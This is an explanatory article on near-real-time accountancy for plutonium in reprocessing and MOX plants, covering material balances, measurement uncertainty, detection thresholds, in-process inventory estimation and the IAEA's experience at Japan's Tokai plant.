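# Near-real-time accountancy for nuclear material, and whether AI accelerators could be counted the same way

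## What is a nuclear material balance, and why is a yearly one too slow?

Near-real-time accountancy (NRTA) is a way of keeping books on plutonium and uranium in plants that handle them as liquids and powders. It is a variant of the older, simpler material balance, which operators traditionally close once a year after stopping the plant and cleaning it out. Under NRTA, the operator closes a balance every few days or weeks while the plant is running and promptly gives the figures to inspectors, who look for signs that material has gone missing. These balances matter internationally because states without nuclear weapons that join the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons accept safeguards, which are checks by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) that nobody has diverted nuclear material from peaceful use. The inspectors are guarding against diversion by the state itself,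 perhaps with the operator's help, so the operator's records have to be good enough to convince an outsider.

### From fuel rods to solution

A reprocessing plant is one of the hardest places to account for nuclear material. Inside a reactor, some of the uranium in the fuel turns into plutonium. The spent fuel is still mostly uranium, with roughly one percent plutonium and some intensely radioactive fission products, and a reprocessing plant separates these. In PUREX (plutonium uranium redox extraction), the process industry uses at commercial scale, machines cut the fuel into short pieces and dissolve it in nitric acid. An organic solvent then draws the uranium and plutonium out of the acid and leaves most of the fission products behind as liquid waste. Further stages separate the uranium from the plutonium. All of this happens behind heavy shielding, where inspectors cannot go.

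Nuclear fuel is easy to account for before it is cut up. Each fuel assembly stays in one piece and has an identity number, so an inspector can count the assemblies in a pond and check their numbers against a list. This is called item accounting. The IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* (2022) uses "item form" for material in individually identifiable units and "bulk form" for loose liquids, gases and powders. Once the fuel is dissolved in acid, there are no units left to count, and if someone drains a few liters from a tank, the remaining solution looks the same. Bulk accounting therefore depends on measurement. To find out how much plutonium a tank holds, the operator determines the volume or weight of the solution, mixes it well, draws a sample and has a laboratory measure the concentration. The operator then multiplies the volume or weight by the concentration, and both figures have errors.

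The plutonium arriving at the plant is also hard to measure. The reactor operator's figure for each assembly is a calculation, and in its 2019 guide for designers of reprocessing plants, the IAEA treats a good direct measurement of spent fuel as not yet feasible or cost effective. The first reliable measurement therefore comes only after the fuel has dissolved. Accountants record the difference between the reactor operator's figure and the plant's own as a "shipper/receiver difference", separate from losses inside the process.

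Plants that make mixed-oxide fuel (MOX) have the same problem in dry form. They blend plutonium oxide powder with uranium oxide, press the blend into pellets and load the pellets into rods. Powder sticks to the equipment, and even the pellets count as bulk material unless they are identified individually. The plant can count items again only once it has finished rods and assemblies. Plutonium that goes through the whole cycle starts as an item, becomes bulk material and ends as an item again, and the accounting difficulty arises while it is in bulk form.

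### The balance and who draws it

Each balance covers a material balance area, which is a whole plant or part of one where the operator can determine how much nuclear material enters, leaves and is present. The IAEA gives the example of a reprocessing plant with four areas: one for receiving, cutting and dissolving the fuel, one for the main chemical process, one for waste and one for the finished products. Dividing the plant helps to locate a discrepancy. The key measurement points are at the areas' boundaries and in the storage tanks, where the material is in a form that can be measured.

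Two figures then have to meet. The book inventory is what ought to be in the area: the last measured inventory, plus what has come in since, minus what has gone out. The physical inventory is what the operator finds there by measuring, or estimating from measurements, everything on hand. The difference between them is the material unaccounted for, or MUF:

$$\text{MUF} = P_B + X - Y - P_E$$

Here $P_B$ is the opening physical inventory, $X$ the receipts and other increases, $Y$ the removals and other decreases (waste included), and $P_E$ the closing physical inventory. Suppose a store opens the year with 100 kg, takes in 40 kg and sends out 60 kg. The book inventory is then 80 kg. If the operator measures 79.5 kg, MUF is 0.5 kg. A positive MUF is an apparent loss and a negative one an apparent gain. The closing inventory becomes the opening inventory of the next period, so an error in measuring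 it also affects the next period's MUF, with the opposite sign.

The operator does nearly all of the measuring. Its staff keep the ledger, take the physical inventory, and calculate MUF and its uncertainty. A national or regional authority checks that the operator follows the rules and sends the reports to the IAEA. The IAEA's inspectors compare those reports with the plant's own records and take independent measurements, usually on a random sample of the tanks and containers. Measuring everything twice at a large plant would, by the IAEA's own account, take huge resources on both sides, so the inspectors work from the operator's balance and must decide whether to believe it.

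### Why MUF is never exactly zero

In an area that holds only items, MUF should be zero, and any other value means that somebody has lost a fuel assembly or made a clerical mistake. In a bulk area, zero would be a coincidence. *Dynamic Materials Accounting Systems* (Smith, Stirpe and Shipley, 1980) describes accounting research at the Los Alamos laboratory in the United States. Using the same equation, it explains that the balance would be zero with perfect measurements and no diversion, but never is in practice because every term is an imperfect measurement.

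Some of the imbalance is material that is still in the building but hasn't been measured. Plutonium plates onto pipe walls, collects in filters and settles in corners of glove boxes (sealed cabinets in which workers handle it through built-in gloves). What stays behind after shutdown is called hold-up. The Citizens' Nuclear Information Center (CNIC), a Japanese group that campaigns against nuclear power, got Japan's figures for 2004 from the Japan Atomic Energy Agency with the help of a member of parliament. CNIC's *Data* gives an apparent loss of 1.0 kg of plutonium at the Tokai reprocessing plant and an apparent *gain* of 11.8 kg at a fuel fabrication plant. Most of the gain was plutonium that had stuck to equipment in glove boxes over the years and that new instruments could finally measure. Presumably it had gone into earlier balances as a series of small losses.

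The rest of the imbalance is measurement error proper, which can be random or systematic. Random error makes some measurements too high and others too low, so averaging many of them reduces it. Systematic error stays the same throughout a series of measurements. If a technician calibrated a tank's level gauge slightly wrong, every reading from that tank is off in the same direction, and averaging more readings won't remove the error.

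An invented plant makes the difference concrete. Let it reprocess 800 tonnes of spent fuel a year, containing 8,000 kg of plutonium, over 200 working days. That is a large commercial plant, and 40 kg of plutonium goes through it on each of those days. Suppose the operator measures each day's 40 kg as one batch, with a random error of 1%, or 0.4 kg. Over the year the errors partly cancel, and their sum grows only with the square root of the number of batches: 0.4 kg times the square root of 200, about 5.7 kg. Now suppose instead that the 1% is systematic. Then the operator is wrong by 0.4 kg in the same direction 200 times over, which makes 80 kg. (Real systematic errors often last only until the next calibration, so the truth may lie somewhere between the two.)

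To judge a MUF, one needs to know how large a MUF the errors alone would produce. This is σMUF, the standard deviation of MUF when nothing is missing. If the errors in the four terms are independent, their squares add:

$$\sigma_{\text{MUF}}^2 = \sigma_{P_B}^2 + \sigma_X^2 + \sigma_Y^2 + \sigma_{P_E}^2$$

After a thorough clean-out, little plutonium remains in the process, and the rest is in tanks that the operator can measure well. The two inventory terms are then small, so the uncertainty of a yearly balance comes mostly from the flows in and out.

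The IAEA lists an expected uncertainty for closing a balance at each type of bulk plant, including 1% for plutonium reprocessing and 0.5% for plutonium fuel fabrication. These values come from operating experience in the 1970s, but the 2022 edition still lists them as what a plant can achieve in normal operation. For the example plant, 1% of the year's 8,000 kg gives a σMUF of about 80 kg.

### How much is too much, and how late is too late

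The IAEA would compare that figure with the significant quantity, roughly the amount of material for which the possibility of making a nuclear explosive cannot be ruled out. For plutonium, this is 8 kg. It differs from a critical mass because it includes an allowance for the metal lost in conversion and machining. The plutonium from the Japanese glove boxes came to about one and a half significant quantities, although CNIC describes the unaccounted-for amount as less than one.

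Some critics think 8 kg is too high. *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* reproduces estimates by the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, that a builder with low technical capability needs 6 kg of weapon-grade plutonium for a 20-kiloton weapon, and a highly capable one needs 3 kg. These estimates do not apply directly to the example plant, because plutonium from ordinary power-reactor fuel has a mix of isotopes that is less convenient for weapons. Still, if the critics are right, any count in significant quantities understates the number of possible bombs.

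Safeguards are also judged by how soon they would detect a loss. The IAEA estimates that a state that had already built and tested everything else in a weapon would need on the order of one to three weeks to turn plutonium nitrate or oxide into finished metal components. If the plutonium were still in spent fuel, it would need one to three months. Reprocessing removes most of that delay, so inspectors have to detect a loss sooner. The IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* (2001) sets a timeliness goal of three months for plutonium in irradiated fuel and one month for separated plutonium, with longer periods possible in states where the IAEA has found no sign of undeclared material or activities. Even one month is a little long, since the conversion might take only a week. The 2022 edition still links the frequency of inspections to timeliness goals, but it defines detection time more loosely, as a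 parameter for planning.

The time goal applies to abrupt diversion, in which somebody takes a significant quantity at once. In protracted diversion, somebody takes small portions that add up to a significant quantity, and the IAEA aims to be able to conclude that nobody has removed that much over the whole balance period.

### What the yearly balance can detect

Someone can take plutonium from a bulk plant without falsifying any records. They remove it, let the operator truthfully record what is left, and hope the shortfall is too small to distinguish from measurement error. The IAEA calls this diversion into MUF. Accountancy can protect against it only by making σMUF small compared with the amount taken.

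For the example plant, the arithmetic goes like this. The inspectors choose a threshold and raise an alarm if MUF exceeds it. Assume that the errors follow a normal distribution, and that the inspectors will tolerate a 5% chance of a false alarm in a year when nothing is missing. The threshold then has to lie 1.645 standard deviations above zero, which is about 132 kg. (Smith and colleagues work through the same step with smaller numbers: a standard deviation of 100 grams and a threshold of 165.) Now let somebody remove an amount $L$. The measured MUF will scatter around $L$ instead of around zero, and the probability of an alarm is

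$$P(\text{alarm}) = \Phi\left(\frac{L}{\sigma_{\text{MUF}}} - 1.645\right)$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If $L$ is exactly at the threshold, the chance of catching it is 50%. To bring that up to 95%, $L$ has to lie another 1.645 standard deviations higher, so

$$L = (1.645 + 1.645)\,\sigma_{\text{MUF}} = 3.29 \times 80\ \text{kg} \approx 263\ \text{kg}$$

That is 33 significant quantities. Somebody who took only one, 8 kg, would face about a 6% chance of an alarm, compared with 5% when nothing is missing. With a stricter false-alarm rate of 1%, which the IAEA gives as an example in 2022, the detectable loss rises to about 318 kg. To detect a single significant quantity with the original 95% detection probability and 5% false-alarm rate, the operator would have to reduce σMUF to 2.4 kg, or 0.03% of the plutonium throughput, which is about 33 times smaller than expected.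 A MOX plant that handled the same 8,000 kg at its expected 0.5% would have half the reprocessing plant's uncertainty, but its detectable loss would still be 132 kg at the original detection and false-alarm rates.

The problem is mostly the size of the plant. Measurement errors tend to be a fixed percentage of the amount measured, so the uncertainty in kilograms grows with throughput, while the amount of plutonium needed for a bomb stays the same. According to CNIC, Tokai separated 259 kg of plutonium in 2004. At 1% uncertainty, σMUF would be 2.6 kg and the detectable loss about 8.5 kg, close to one significant quantity. A method that is just about adequate at a small plant is therefore far from adequate at a large one, even if the measurements are equally good. Marvin Miller of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology examined the weakness of safeguards at large plants in a 1990 paper that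 *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran and Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion* describes as seminal.

Inspectors don't rely on the balance alone. They also have cameras, seals and radiation monitors, and they check that the pipework matches the drawings, so a theft of 250 kg of plutonium from the example plant could be caught even if the balance missed it. The Japanese government made this point in reply to its critics, and it is fair but incomplete. The balance is the only check that would register a loss by a route nobody had thought to watch, and its detection threshold is 263 kg.

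Delay is a separate problem, and small plants have it too. If somebody removes plutonium in the first week of the year, the loss doesn't appear in a balance until the operator cleans out the plant and closes the books at the end of the year, and the laboratory results may take longer still. By the IAEA's estimate of conversion times, the metal components could have been ready about eleven months earlier. Better instruments would not shorten this delay. More frequent inventories would, but each traditional inventory requires stopping the plant and flushing it out, and Smith and colleagues point out that a plant can do that only so often and still produce anything. To meet a one-month goal, the operator has to draw up the balance while the plant is running and plutonium is still moving through the pipes.

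## How does near-real-time accountancy work, step by step?

Instead of shutting down the plant, the operator can take stock with the plutonium still in it. Under the IAEA's 2022 definition of NRTA, the operator has to provide detailed records of everything that contains nuclear material and of every change, along with the uncertainty of each measured quantity. Where the operator can't measure the material inside the process, it has to use a documented method to estimate how much is in each piece of equipment, and state the uncertainty of the estimate.

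"Near real time" here means days or weeks. *Statistical analysis and Kalman filtering applied to nuclear materials accountancy* (Annibal, 1990), a thesis based on a reprocessing plant at Dounreay in Scotland, describes calculating a balance perhaps once a day. At Rokkasho the interval is about ten days, according to *Lessons Learned in International Safeguards* (Ehinger and Johnson, 2009). Much of the delay comes from laboratory analysis. *Overview Report of the International Workshop on the Near-Real-Time Accountancy Measure* (Gupta, 1983) collects the work of specialists who met at Karlsruhe in West Germany to study the method for a large plant. They thought the operator could draw samples from the tanks within an hour, but analyzing them might take up to a week. Ideally, they wanted the whole measurement to take less time than the solution spends in a tank, roughly 8 to 24 hours, so that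 inspectors could check a figure while the solution was still there.

### Taking stock without emptying the plant

For the yearly inventory, the operator stops feeding in fuel and keeps the process running until most of the plutonium has moved from the equipment into tanks. If a lot stays behind, workers may have to take equipment apart and clean it. The IAEA's *International Safeguards in the Design of Reprocessing Plants* advises that doing this routinely for the inventories between the yearly ones is generally not cost effective. For these interim inventories, the operator leaves the plutonium where it is and works out how much there is.

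The in-process inventory is the material inside the running plant at the chosen moment. It can be determined because most of the plutonium is usually in buffer tanks, which hold solution between one stage of the process and the next. The Karlsruhe workshop designed a reference plant that would reprocess 1,000 tonnes of fuel a year and take in 50 kg of plutonium a day. In normal operation it would contain about 555 kg of plutonium, of which 525 kg would be in about 25 tanks. The other 30 kg, in equipment such as extraction columns and the evaporator that concentrates the product, is the unmeasured inventory, which the operator has to estimate. Sellinschegg, Ikawa and colleagues (1983), in *Near Real Time Material Accountancy*, describe the same split for most reprocessing plants and warn that the plutonium in the extraction system could make the method less sensitive.

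*Meeting timeliness requirements in reprocessing plants*, an IAEA paper, describes checks elsewhere on the site, in the fuel pond and the plutonium store, as relatively simple because the inventories there are static.

The operator can balance the books even though 30 kg is only roughly known, because MUF depends on the difference between the opening and closing inventories. If exactly 30 kg is in the equipment on both occasions, it cancels out, and the operator doesn't need to know the amount. J. E. Lovett of the IAEA made this point in a 1982 paper that Gupta reprints. Material that the operator never measures shows up as MUF in the first balance, when the plant has just filled up. After that, only changes in its amount show up.

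The yearly clean-out continues alongside NRTA. Under the IAEA's rules, the formal balance period still runs from one physical inventory taking to the next, and the frequent inventories are interim ones within it. The clean-out also lets the operator check whether the year's estimates were accurate.

### Choosing the moment

The operator first chooses a cut-off time, the moment to which every figure in the inventory will refer. A common time matters because solution moves between tanks while the plant is running. If solution moved from one tank to another between noon and two o'clock, an operator who measured the first tank at noon and the second at two could count the same plutonium twice. An operator who measured them in the opposite order could miss it.

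A good cut-off time is when as much of the plutonium as possible is in calibrated tanks. Ehinger and Johnson write that experience at the Tokai plant showed the need for operating rules for choosing this time. Collecting all the data for a flowing process at one declared time was a critical problem there. Lovett's paper discusses scheduling the inventory for when the operator routinely empties the product evaporator. In the Karlsruhe reference plant, the evaporator holds 12 of the 30 kg of unmeasured plutonium, so good timing alone could substantially reduce the unmeasured amount.

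Nobody can sample 25 tanks at once, but instruments can record the level in every tank continuously, so the volumes can all refer to the cut-off time even if the samples come a little later. A later sample is still valid as long as nothing has flowed into the tank to change the concentration. If a tank has to keep receiving solution, the operator needs a record of what went in and out between the cut-off and the sampling.

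### Measuring a tank

The tanks are behind shielding, so the operator measures the liquid in them by its pressure. Narrow pipes called dip tubes run down into the tank, and air bubbles slowly out of their lower ends. To push a bubble out, the air has to overcome the pressure of the liquid at that depth, and a gauge outside the shielding can read that pressure. For a tube whose end is a depth $h$ below the surface,

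$$p = \rho g h$$

where $p$ is the pressure in excess of that above the liquid, $\rho$ is the liquid's density and $g$ is the acceleration due to gravity. One tube isn't enough, because a high reading could mean a deep liquid or a dense one. So the operator uses a second tube that ends a known distance $d$ higher up. The difference between the two pressures, $\Delta p = \rho g d$, gives the density, and dividing one equation by the other gives the depth:

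$$h = d\,\frac{p}{\Delta p}$$

In a hypothetical tank, the ends of the tubes are 0.5 m apart. If the pressures differ by 6.62 kilopascals, the liquid's density is 1.35 kg per liter. If the lower tube then reads 39.7 kilopascals, its end is 3.0 m below the surface.

Converting depth to volume requires a calibration, because tanks contain pipes and other fittings and aren't perfectly regular. Before the plant starts up, the operator adds known amounts of liquid to the tank, one at a time, and records the pressure after each. Say the calibration shows that a depth of 3.0 m corresponds to 20,000 liters. Errors in the calibration are one of the main sources of systematic error.

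Next, the laboratory measures the plutonium concentration in a sample from the tank. If it finds 2 grams per liter, which is typical of freshly dissolved fuel, the tank holds 40 kg. Even with a perfect analysis, this figure will be wrong if the sample doesn't represent the whole tank. Several participants at the Karlsruhe workshop said that in working plants, sampling errors are often larger than the errors in the laboratory measurement.

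Temperature also complicates the calculation. Some laboratories report plutonium per gram of solution instead of per liter, so the operator also needs the solution's density at the tank's temperature, not the laboratory's. In the calculation for Dounreay, Annibal allows for both temperatures and for the expansion of the nitric acid and the steel tank. The density can come from the laboratory or the dip tubes, so the operator can calculate the same mass in several ways. Annibal combined the results, giving more weight to the more precise ones, which reduced the random error without new instruments.

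In its calculations, the Karlsruhe workshop assumed random and systematic errors of 1% each for the plutonium in a process tank. It described its error figures as somewhat conservative.

### Estimating what is in the columns

None of this works for an extraction column. In one type, the pulse column, acid solution flows down a tall vessel while solvent rises through it, and regular pulses mix the two. Plutonium moves from the acid to the solvent, so its concentration varies with height. The column is also always full, so measuring the level doesn't help.

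Lovett suggested a simple estimate. Picture an empty extraction system that begins to fill with solution. At the moment it is full and liquid starts to leave, the plutonium inside must equal everything that has flowed in:

$$I = V_f \, C_f \, R$$

Here $V_f$ is the flow of the feed solution in liters per minute, $C_f$ its plutonium concentration, and $R$ the time in minutes that the system takes to fill. If the feed carries 40 kg of plutonium a day and the system takes six hours to fill, the full system contains 10 kg. The formula stays valid afterwards if the system is in a steady state, with as much plutonium leaving as entering. To cover other conditions, Lovett proposed a correction based on the plutonium concentration in the liquid waste, since a column that extracts poorly should lose more plutonium to the waste. But nobody had yet worked out how large the correction should be, or shown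 that the effect was measurable in practice.

The Karlsruhe group tested three more detailed models. One assumes that the concentration changes exponentially along the column, and another divides the column into idealized stages and adds up the plutonium in each. The third starts from a known steady state and adjusts for small departures from it. The operator can find that steady state by running the column until it settles, draining it into a tank and measuring what comes out. When the group raised the flows and concentrations in the models by 10%, the estimated inventories changed roughly in proportion. This shows that the models behave sensibly, but the group had little data from real columns to test them against. The operator of Rokkasho later built scale models of its own equipment for such tests. The IAEA advises periodically checking such formulas against measurements of the material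 recovered in clean-outs.

The operator already collects much of the information to control the process. *In-Process Inventory Estimation in a Reprocessing Facility for Near-Real-Time Accounting* (Ellis, Ehinger and Plummer, 1981) describes a system at Barnwell, a large American plant that never operated commercially. A computer calculated the inventory from routine process readings and sample results, with no shutdown or special measurements. In demonstration runs, Ellis and colleagues closed balances as often as every hour. This shows that the calculation can be very fast, but the runs used uranium, without the radiation and residues that come with spent fuel.

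### Closing the balance

The operator then adds up what has crossed the boundary of the material balance area since the last cut-off. In the main process area, the receipts are batches of dissolved fuel, which the operator measures in the input accountability tank. The removals are the purified plutonium solution and the waste. Waste is hard to measure, and the Karlsruhe workshop assumed an error of 25% for liquid waste and 50% for the empty pieces of fuel cladding. These errors apply to small amounts, since the reference plant would lose only about 70 of its 10,000 kg of plutonium a year to waste.

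Every transfer must be assigned to exactly one period. Suppose a 40 kg batch of plutonium arrives just before the cut-off, and the operator records it as a receipt but forgets to include it in the closing inventory. The balance for that period will show an apparent loss of 40 kg, and the next will show an equal apparent gain, even though no plutonium is missing.

The example plant from the yearly calculation shows how a balance closes. It takes in 400 kg of plutonium in ten days and has an in-process inventory of about 200 kg. Say the opening inventory is exactly 200 kg, and 396 kg leaves during the ten days. The book inventory is then 204 kg. If the operator finds 201 kg at the cut-off,

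$$\text{MUF} = 200 + 400 - 396 - 201 = 3\ \text{kg}$$

The operator reports this to the inspectors with the supporting data. The 201 kg then becomes the opening inventory for the next balance. Any error in it carries over too, so the statistical tests have to allow for the link between successive balances.

### Is 3 kg a lot?

As with the yearly balance, that depends on σMUF. Assume that measuring the flow in and out over the ten days involves a random error of 4 kg and a systematic error of 4 kg, each 1% of the 400 kg. Assume also that the operator knows the in-process inventory to within 2 kg, again 1%, at both the start and the end. If these errors are independent,

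$$\sigma_{\text{MUF}}^2 = 4^2 + 4^2 + 2^2 + 2^2 = 16 + 16 + 4 + 4 = 40$$

and σMUF is the square root of 40, about 6.3 kg. An apparent loss of 3 kg is less than half of that, so it is nothing unusual.

At the same detection and false-alarm rates as before, the detectable loss is 3.29 times σMUF, or about 21 kg. That is 2.6 significant quantities, compared with 33 for the yearly balance. Inspectors would learn of the loss within days or weeks of the cut-off instead of at the end of the year. The two figures aren't quite comparable, though, because the 21 kg has to disappear within a single ten-day period, and someone could take less in each period. The 5% false-alarm rate also now applies to each of the 20 balances in the plant's 200 working days, which would mean about one false alarm a year.

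In this example, the flow contributes 32 of the 40 units of variance, or 80%. Its 4 kg random error is a cautious figure because it treats the ten days' flow as a single measurement, much as the variance formula in Sandia National Laboratories' accountancy software, MAPIT, does. If the operator instead measured ten daily batches with independent random errors of 1% each, the errors would partly cancel and total only 1.3 kg. σMUF would fall to about 5.1 kg and the detectable loss to about 17 kg. The systematic error would stay at 4 kg and account for most of the remaining variance. Similarly, the Karlsruhe workshop found that the systematic error of the input accountability tank was the most important single contribution to the uncertainty in its reference plant.

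Closing the balance more often reduces the flow error, because less plutonium passes through in each period, but the inventory error stays the same. On the original assumptions, a five-day balance has 8 units of variance from the flow and 8 from the inventory, so σMUF is 4 kg and the detectable loss is about 13 kg. A one-day balance has 0.3 units from the flow but still 8 from the inventory, so the detectable loss is about 9.5 kg. Even closing a balance every minute would not bring the detectable loss below 9.3 kg. Beyond a certain point, more frequent balances help little unless the operator can also measure the inventory better.

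That point depends on the plant. M. Küchle of the Karlsruhe research center estimated the errors for the reference plant, which has a larger inventory relative to its flow. Over one week, the flow contributed 2.7 kg of uncertainty (at two standard deviations), while the inventory contributed at least 11.6 kg. The flow contributed nearly as much as the inventory only after about four weeks.

Some of the inventory error may cancel out. If a tank's calibration is 1% too high and the tank is equally full at both cut-off times, the opening and closing inventories are wrong by the same amount and MUF isn't affected. Sandia National Laboratories subtracts a term for this cancellation in its formula. The cancellation gives the operator a reason, besides keeping the unmeasured inventory small, to choose cut-off times when the plant is in much the same state.

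### If the unmeasured inventory is poorly known

The 2 kg error at each end assumes that the operator has a good idea of what is in the columns. Suppose that 10 of the example plant's 200 kg is in equipment that the operator can't measure, about the same share as in the reference plant. An extra error of 10% on that amount, or 1 kg at each cut-off, would hardly matter, and the detectable loss would stay at about 21 kg. But if the operator knows it only to within 50%, there is an extra 5 kg of error at each end:

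$$\sigma_{\text{MUF}}^2 = 40 + 5^2 + 5^2 = 90$$

σMUF rises to 9.5 kg and the detectable loss to 31 kg, almost four significant quantities. One-twentieth of the inventory would then be responsible for more than half of the variance. Küchle found a similar effect, though a smaller one. Raising the error on the 26 kg in process equipment from 10% to 50% increased the uncertainty of the whole inventory from 11.6 to 17.2 kg.

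People disagreed about which of these cases was more realistic. The simplest form of NRTA measures only the tanks and treats everything else as constant. This appeals to operators because it adds little work and doesn't require them to show inspectors commercially sensitive details of the extraction process. For its main calculations, the Karlsruhe workshop assumed that the unmeasured inventory was constant or varied by no more than about 10%. Lovett noted that some people put the variation at only about 5% in normal operation, but that no published data supported this.

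Lovett's limited data suggested that the inventory varied. In a field test of NRTA, the plutonium concentration of the dissolved fuel varied by a factor of almost two, and successive batches often differed by as much as 15% even when the fuel was nominally identical. With these figures, Lovett's formula gave an average of 3.1 kg of plutonium in the extraction system, with a standard deviation of 1.6 kg, or 52%. Earlier calculations had assumed a constant 2.5 kg. Using the new estimates made the running total of MUF visibly smoother, which suggests that they reflected real changes in the inventory. But Lovett didn't know whether they were correct, and strongly suspected that the system had not always been near a steady state. One of the workshop's groups had also seen the acid level in tanks at a small Karlsruhe plant fluctuate by about 50%, and concluded that the plutonium in process equipment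 probably fluctuated significantly too. A constant inventory therefore looks like a poor assumption, at least without evidence from the particular plant.

Sudden changes are at least noticeable. A column can flood if its pulses are too weak or too strong. Plutonium then builds up inside the column before leaving with the liquid waste, so a balance closed at the wrong moment shows a loss that later disappears. The operator has to stop the column, let the liquids separate and restart it, so there should be other signs that something went wrong.

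A slow change is more troublesome. Radiation damages the solvent, and a fine solid called crud forms in it. The solvent then extracts less well, and the amount of plutonium in the column slowly rises. Lovett imagined a plant whose balances show a steady loss of a few hundred grams a week, which the operator blames on crud. At 300 grams a week, the loss would total about 8.6 kg over the example plant's 200 days of continuous running, slightly more than a significant quantity. The inspectors would see the same figures if somebody were removing the plutonium. To tell the two apart from the accounts alone, they would need an independent estimate of what is in the column, or have to wait until the operator cleaned it out.

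## What happened when near-real-time accountancy was tried at Tokai?

Much of the practical experience with spent fuel, which the Barnwell runs lacked, comes from the Tokai Reprocessing Plant, Japan's first, which started up in 1977 about 100 km north of Tokyo. *Analysis of Uranium, Plutonium and Fission Product Nuclides in Process Solution* (Yamamoto, Horigome and colleagues, 2025) gives its maximum capacity as 0.7 tonnes of uranium a day, about a sixth of the example plant's rate. Three other plants at the site turn plutonium into mixed-oxide powder and fuel. The operator was the government-funded Power Reactor and Nuclear Fuel Development Corporation (PNC), whose successor is the Japan Atomic Energy Agency.

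### How Tokai became the test site

The Carter administration took office in 1977 and called on its allies to stop reprocessing, just as Tokai was about to begin. The negotiations that followed between the United States and Japan, which Takeda (2010) examines in *Relationship in the 1970s and Nuclear Power Development*, led to a deal the same year. According to *Nuclear fuel cycle in Japan*, an article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, Tokai could process up to 99 tons of American-origin fuel, and Japan would store the plutonium for an initial two years instead of turning it into reactor fuel.

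The Tokai Advanced Safeguards Technology Exercise (TASTEX) ran from February 1978 to May 1981, with Japan, the United States, France and the IAEA taking part. It had 13 tasks, according to *PNC activities in international safeguards cooperation*, a conference paper from the operator. Many of them were about better measurements. In September 1979, engineers replaced water-filled gauges on the input accountability tank and the plutonium product tank with electronic pressure gauges, which made the volume measurements much more accurate. *Demonstration of an automated electromanometer for measurement of solution in accountability vessels* covers the new gauges' performance in routine use.

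Another instrument, from Los Alamos, measured the plutonium concentration by shining gamma rays through the solution. Plutonium absorbs gamma rays much more strongly just above a certain energy, called the K-edge, than just below it. Comparing how much gets through at two energies gives the concentration without chemical separation. *In-plant measurements of gamma-ray transmissions for precise K-edge and passive assay* describes a field test of the instrument that lasted more than two years.

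NRTA was also part of TASTEX. The IAEA had issued provisional guidelines in January 1980 that covered both abrupt and protracted diversion, and it needed a way to meet them at large bulk plants. Lovett (1981), in *Near-Real-Time Materials Accountancy in an international Perspective*, describes NRTA as one of two proposed ways to do this. The other was greater use of containment and surveillance, such as seals and cameras.

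The feasibility study for Tokai strongly favored NRTA. In *An integrated Near-Real-Time Materials Accountancy Safeguards system*, Sawahata, Ikawa and colleagues reported in 1981 that the proposed scheme would meet the IAEA's goals for both quantity and timeliness. They based this conclusion on initial results for the process area, and only later added field tests, procedures for inspectors to verify the data, and coverage of the fuel pond and the product store. Within a year Lovett, a co-author, was expressing doubts about how well anyone could estimate the plutonium in the extraction equipment.

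A full-scale field test followed from September to December 1985. The Japan Atomic Energy Research Institute had built a computer system so that plant staff could analyze a series of MUF values on the spot. *An NRTA data processing system*, a report from the institute, concludes that the system would provide enough information under real plant conditions. This finding is mainly about data handling and doesn't establish whether a real loss would have been detectable.

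In 1987 the IAEA began an improvement plan for Tokai that lasted about ten years. It started with 28 things to improve, and in 1995 the IAEA consolidated those that remained into 11 tasks. According to Ehinger and Johnson, the plan revealed that the IAEA didn't understand the plant's operations well enough and had had little or no say in its design. The people who built and ran the plant had not made safeguards a priority, and early attempts to add them had been unusable or inadequate. This assessment is far less optimistic than the view in 1981. Johnson was in a position to know, having headed the IAEA's safeguards project for Rokkasho.

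### When routine use began

Ehinger and Johnson write that people had studied NRTA at the reprocessing plant since 1978 but did not implement it until 1991. *Near Real Time Accountancy at JNC-1* (Richet 2014), an IAEA paper, gives the year as 2000. It also gives dates for the sister plants: 1999 for the main fuel plant, 2007 for a second plant that combined fuel fabrication with research, and 2014 for the plant that converts plutonium solution into powder.

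A change of software probably explains the difference. Richet, Norman and colleagues write in *25 years of NRTA as an IAEA Safeguards tool* that the IAEA introduced NRTA at Japanese MOX plants in the mid-1990s, once computers were powerful enough to do the calculations on site. Its program was proprietary and soon became obsolete. In 1997 the IAEA decided to replace it, and in 1999 it redesigned the software for two Japanese MOX plants. The new system could also run calculations written specifically for the Tokai reprocessing plant, which had not been possible before.

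The dates of 1999 and 2000 fit the arrival of the new software, and 1991 fits an earlier, simpler evaluation of the monthly balance. None of these sources states this explicitly, but 1999 is unlikely to be the first use at the fuel plant if the IAEA was already using NRTA at such plants in the mid-1990s.

The new calculations also allowed for the calibration errors shared by volumes measured in the same tank. Treating those errors as independent gives the wrong σMUF. Whatever check was used at the reprocessing plant in 1991 was therefore cruder than the one inspectors had from 2000.

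### What went wrong in practice

While the plant was running, the IAEA kept one inspector there on each of three shifts and sent more for the monthly interim inventory. The inspectors then had limited time to verify the operator's figures.

Ehinger and Johnson describe the lack of reliable operator error estimates as a major problem. These estimates matter because the alarm threshold is a multiple of σMUF. Suppose the operator's figures imply a σMUF of 2 kg for a monthly balance. The inspectors then set the threshold at 3.3 kg and expect a false alarm in one balance out of twenty. If σMUF is really 4 kg, false alarms will occur in one balance out of five, and the inspectors will probably learn to ignore alarms. If it is really 1 kg, false alarms almost disappear, but the threshold is twice as high as it needs to be. An operator that overstates its errors, even out of caution, therefore makes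 a loss easier to hide. To solve the problem at Tokai, the operator had to establish the random and systematic error of every relevant measurement and keep the figures up to date.

The unmeasured inventory, which at Tokai included even the small pots used for sampling, caused similar trouble. The operator had to estimate it separately for different operating conditions.

Inspectors also found the software hard to use. Its results needed regular interpretation and follow-up, so inspectors could not always reach a conclusion quickly, even when the calculation was fast. Documentation seems to have been a lasting weakness too. Japan's Nuclear Material Control Center (NMCC) lists a task to document the IAEA's NRTA system and gather requirements for it, which began in February 2018 and was still open in 2026.

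The operator handed over its data on diskettes, which was an improvement on a small German plant where inspectors had at one time carried their records back to headquarters in paper bags. But Tokai was only partly digital, and its instruments did not feed data directly to the accountancy office, which delayed the reports. The original instruments could not be connected to a computer, so the operator had to replace them as better ones became available. Ehinger and Johnson call it nearly impossible to install data lines in a plant that is already built. The IAEA also wanted equipment that could take samples with no inspector present, but concluded that fitting it at Tokai would be too intrusive and too expensive.

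The retrofitted tank instruments were still useful because they continuously measured the level in the main tanks, which let inspectors follow the solution between inventories. For years, though, inspectors mostly did this by looking at graphs and relying on experience.

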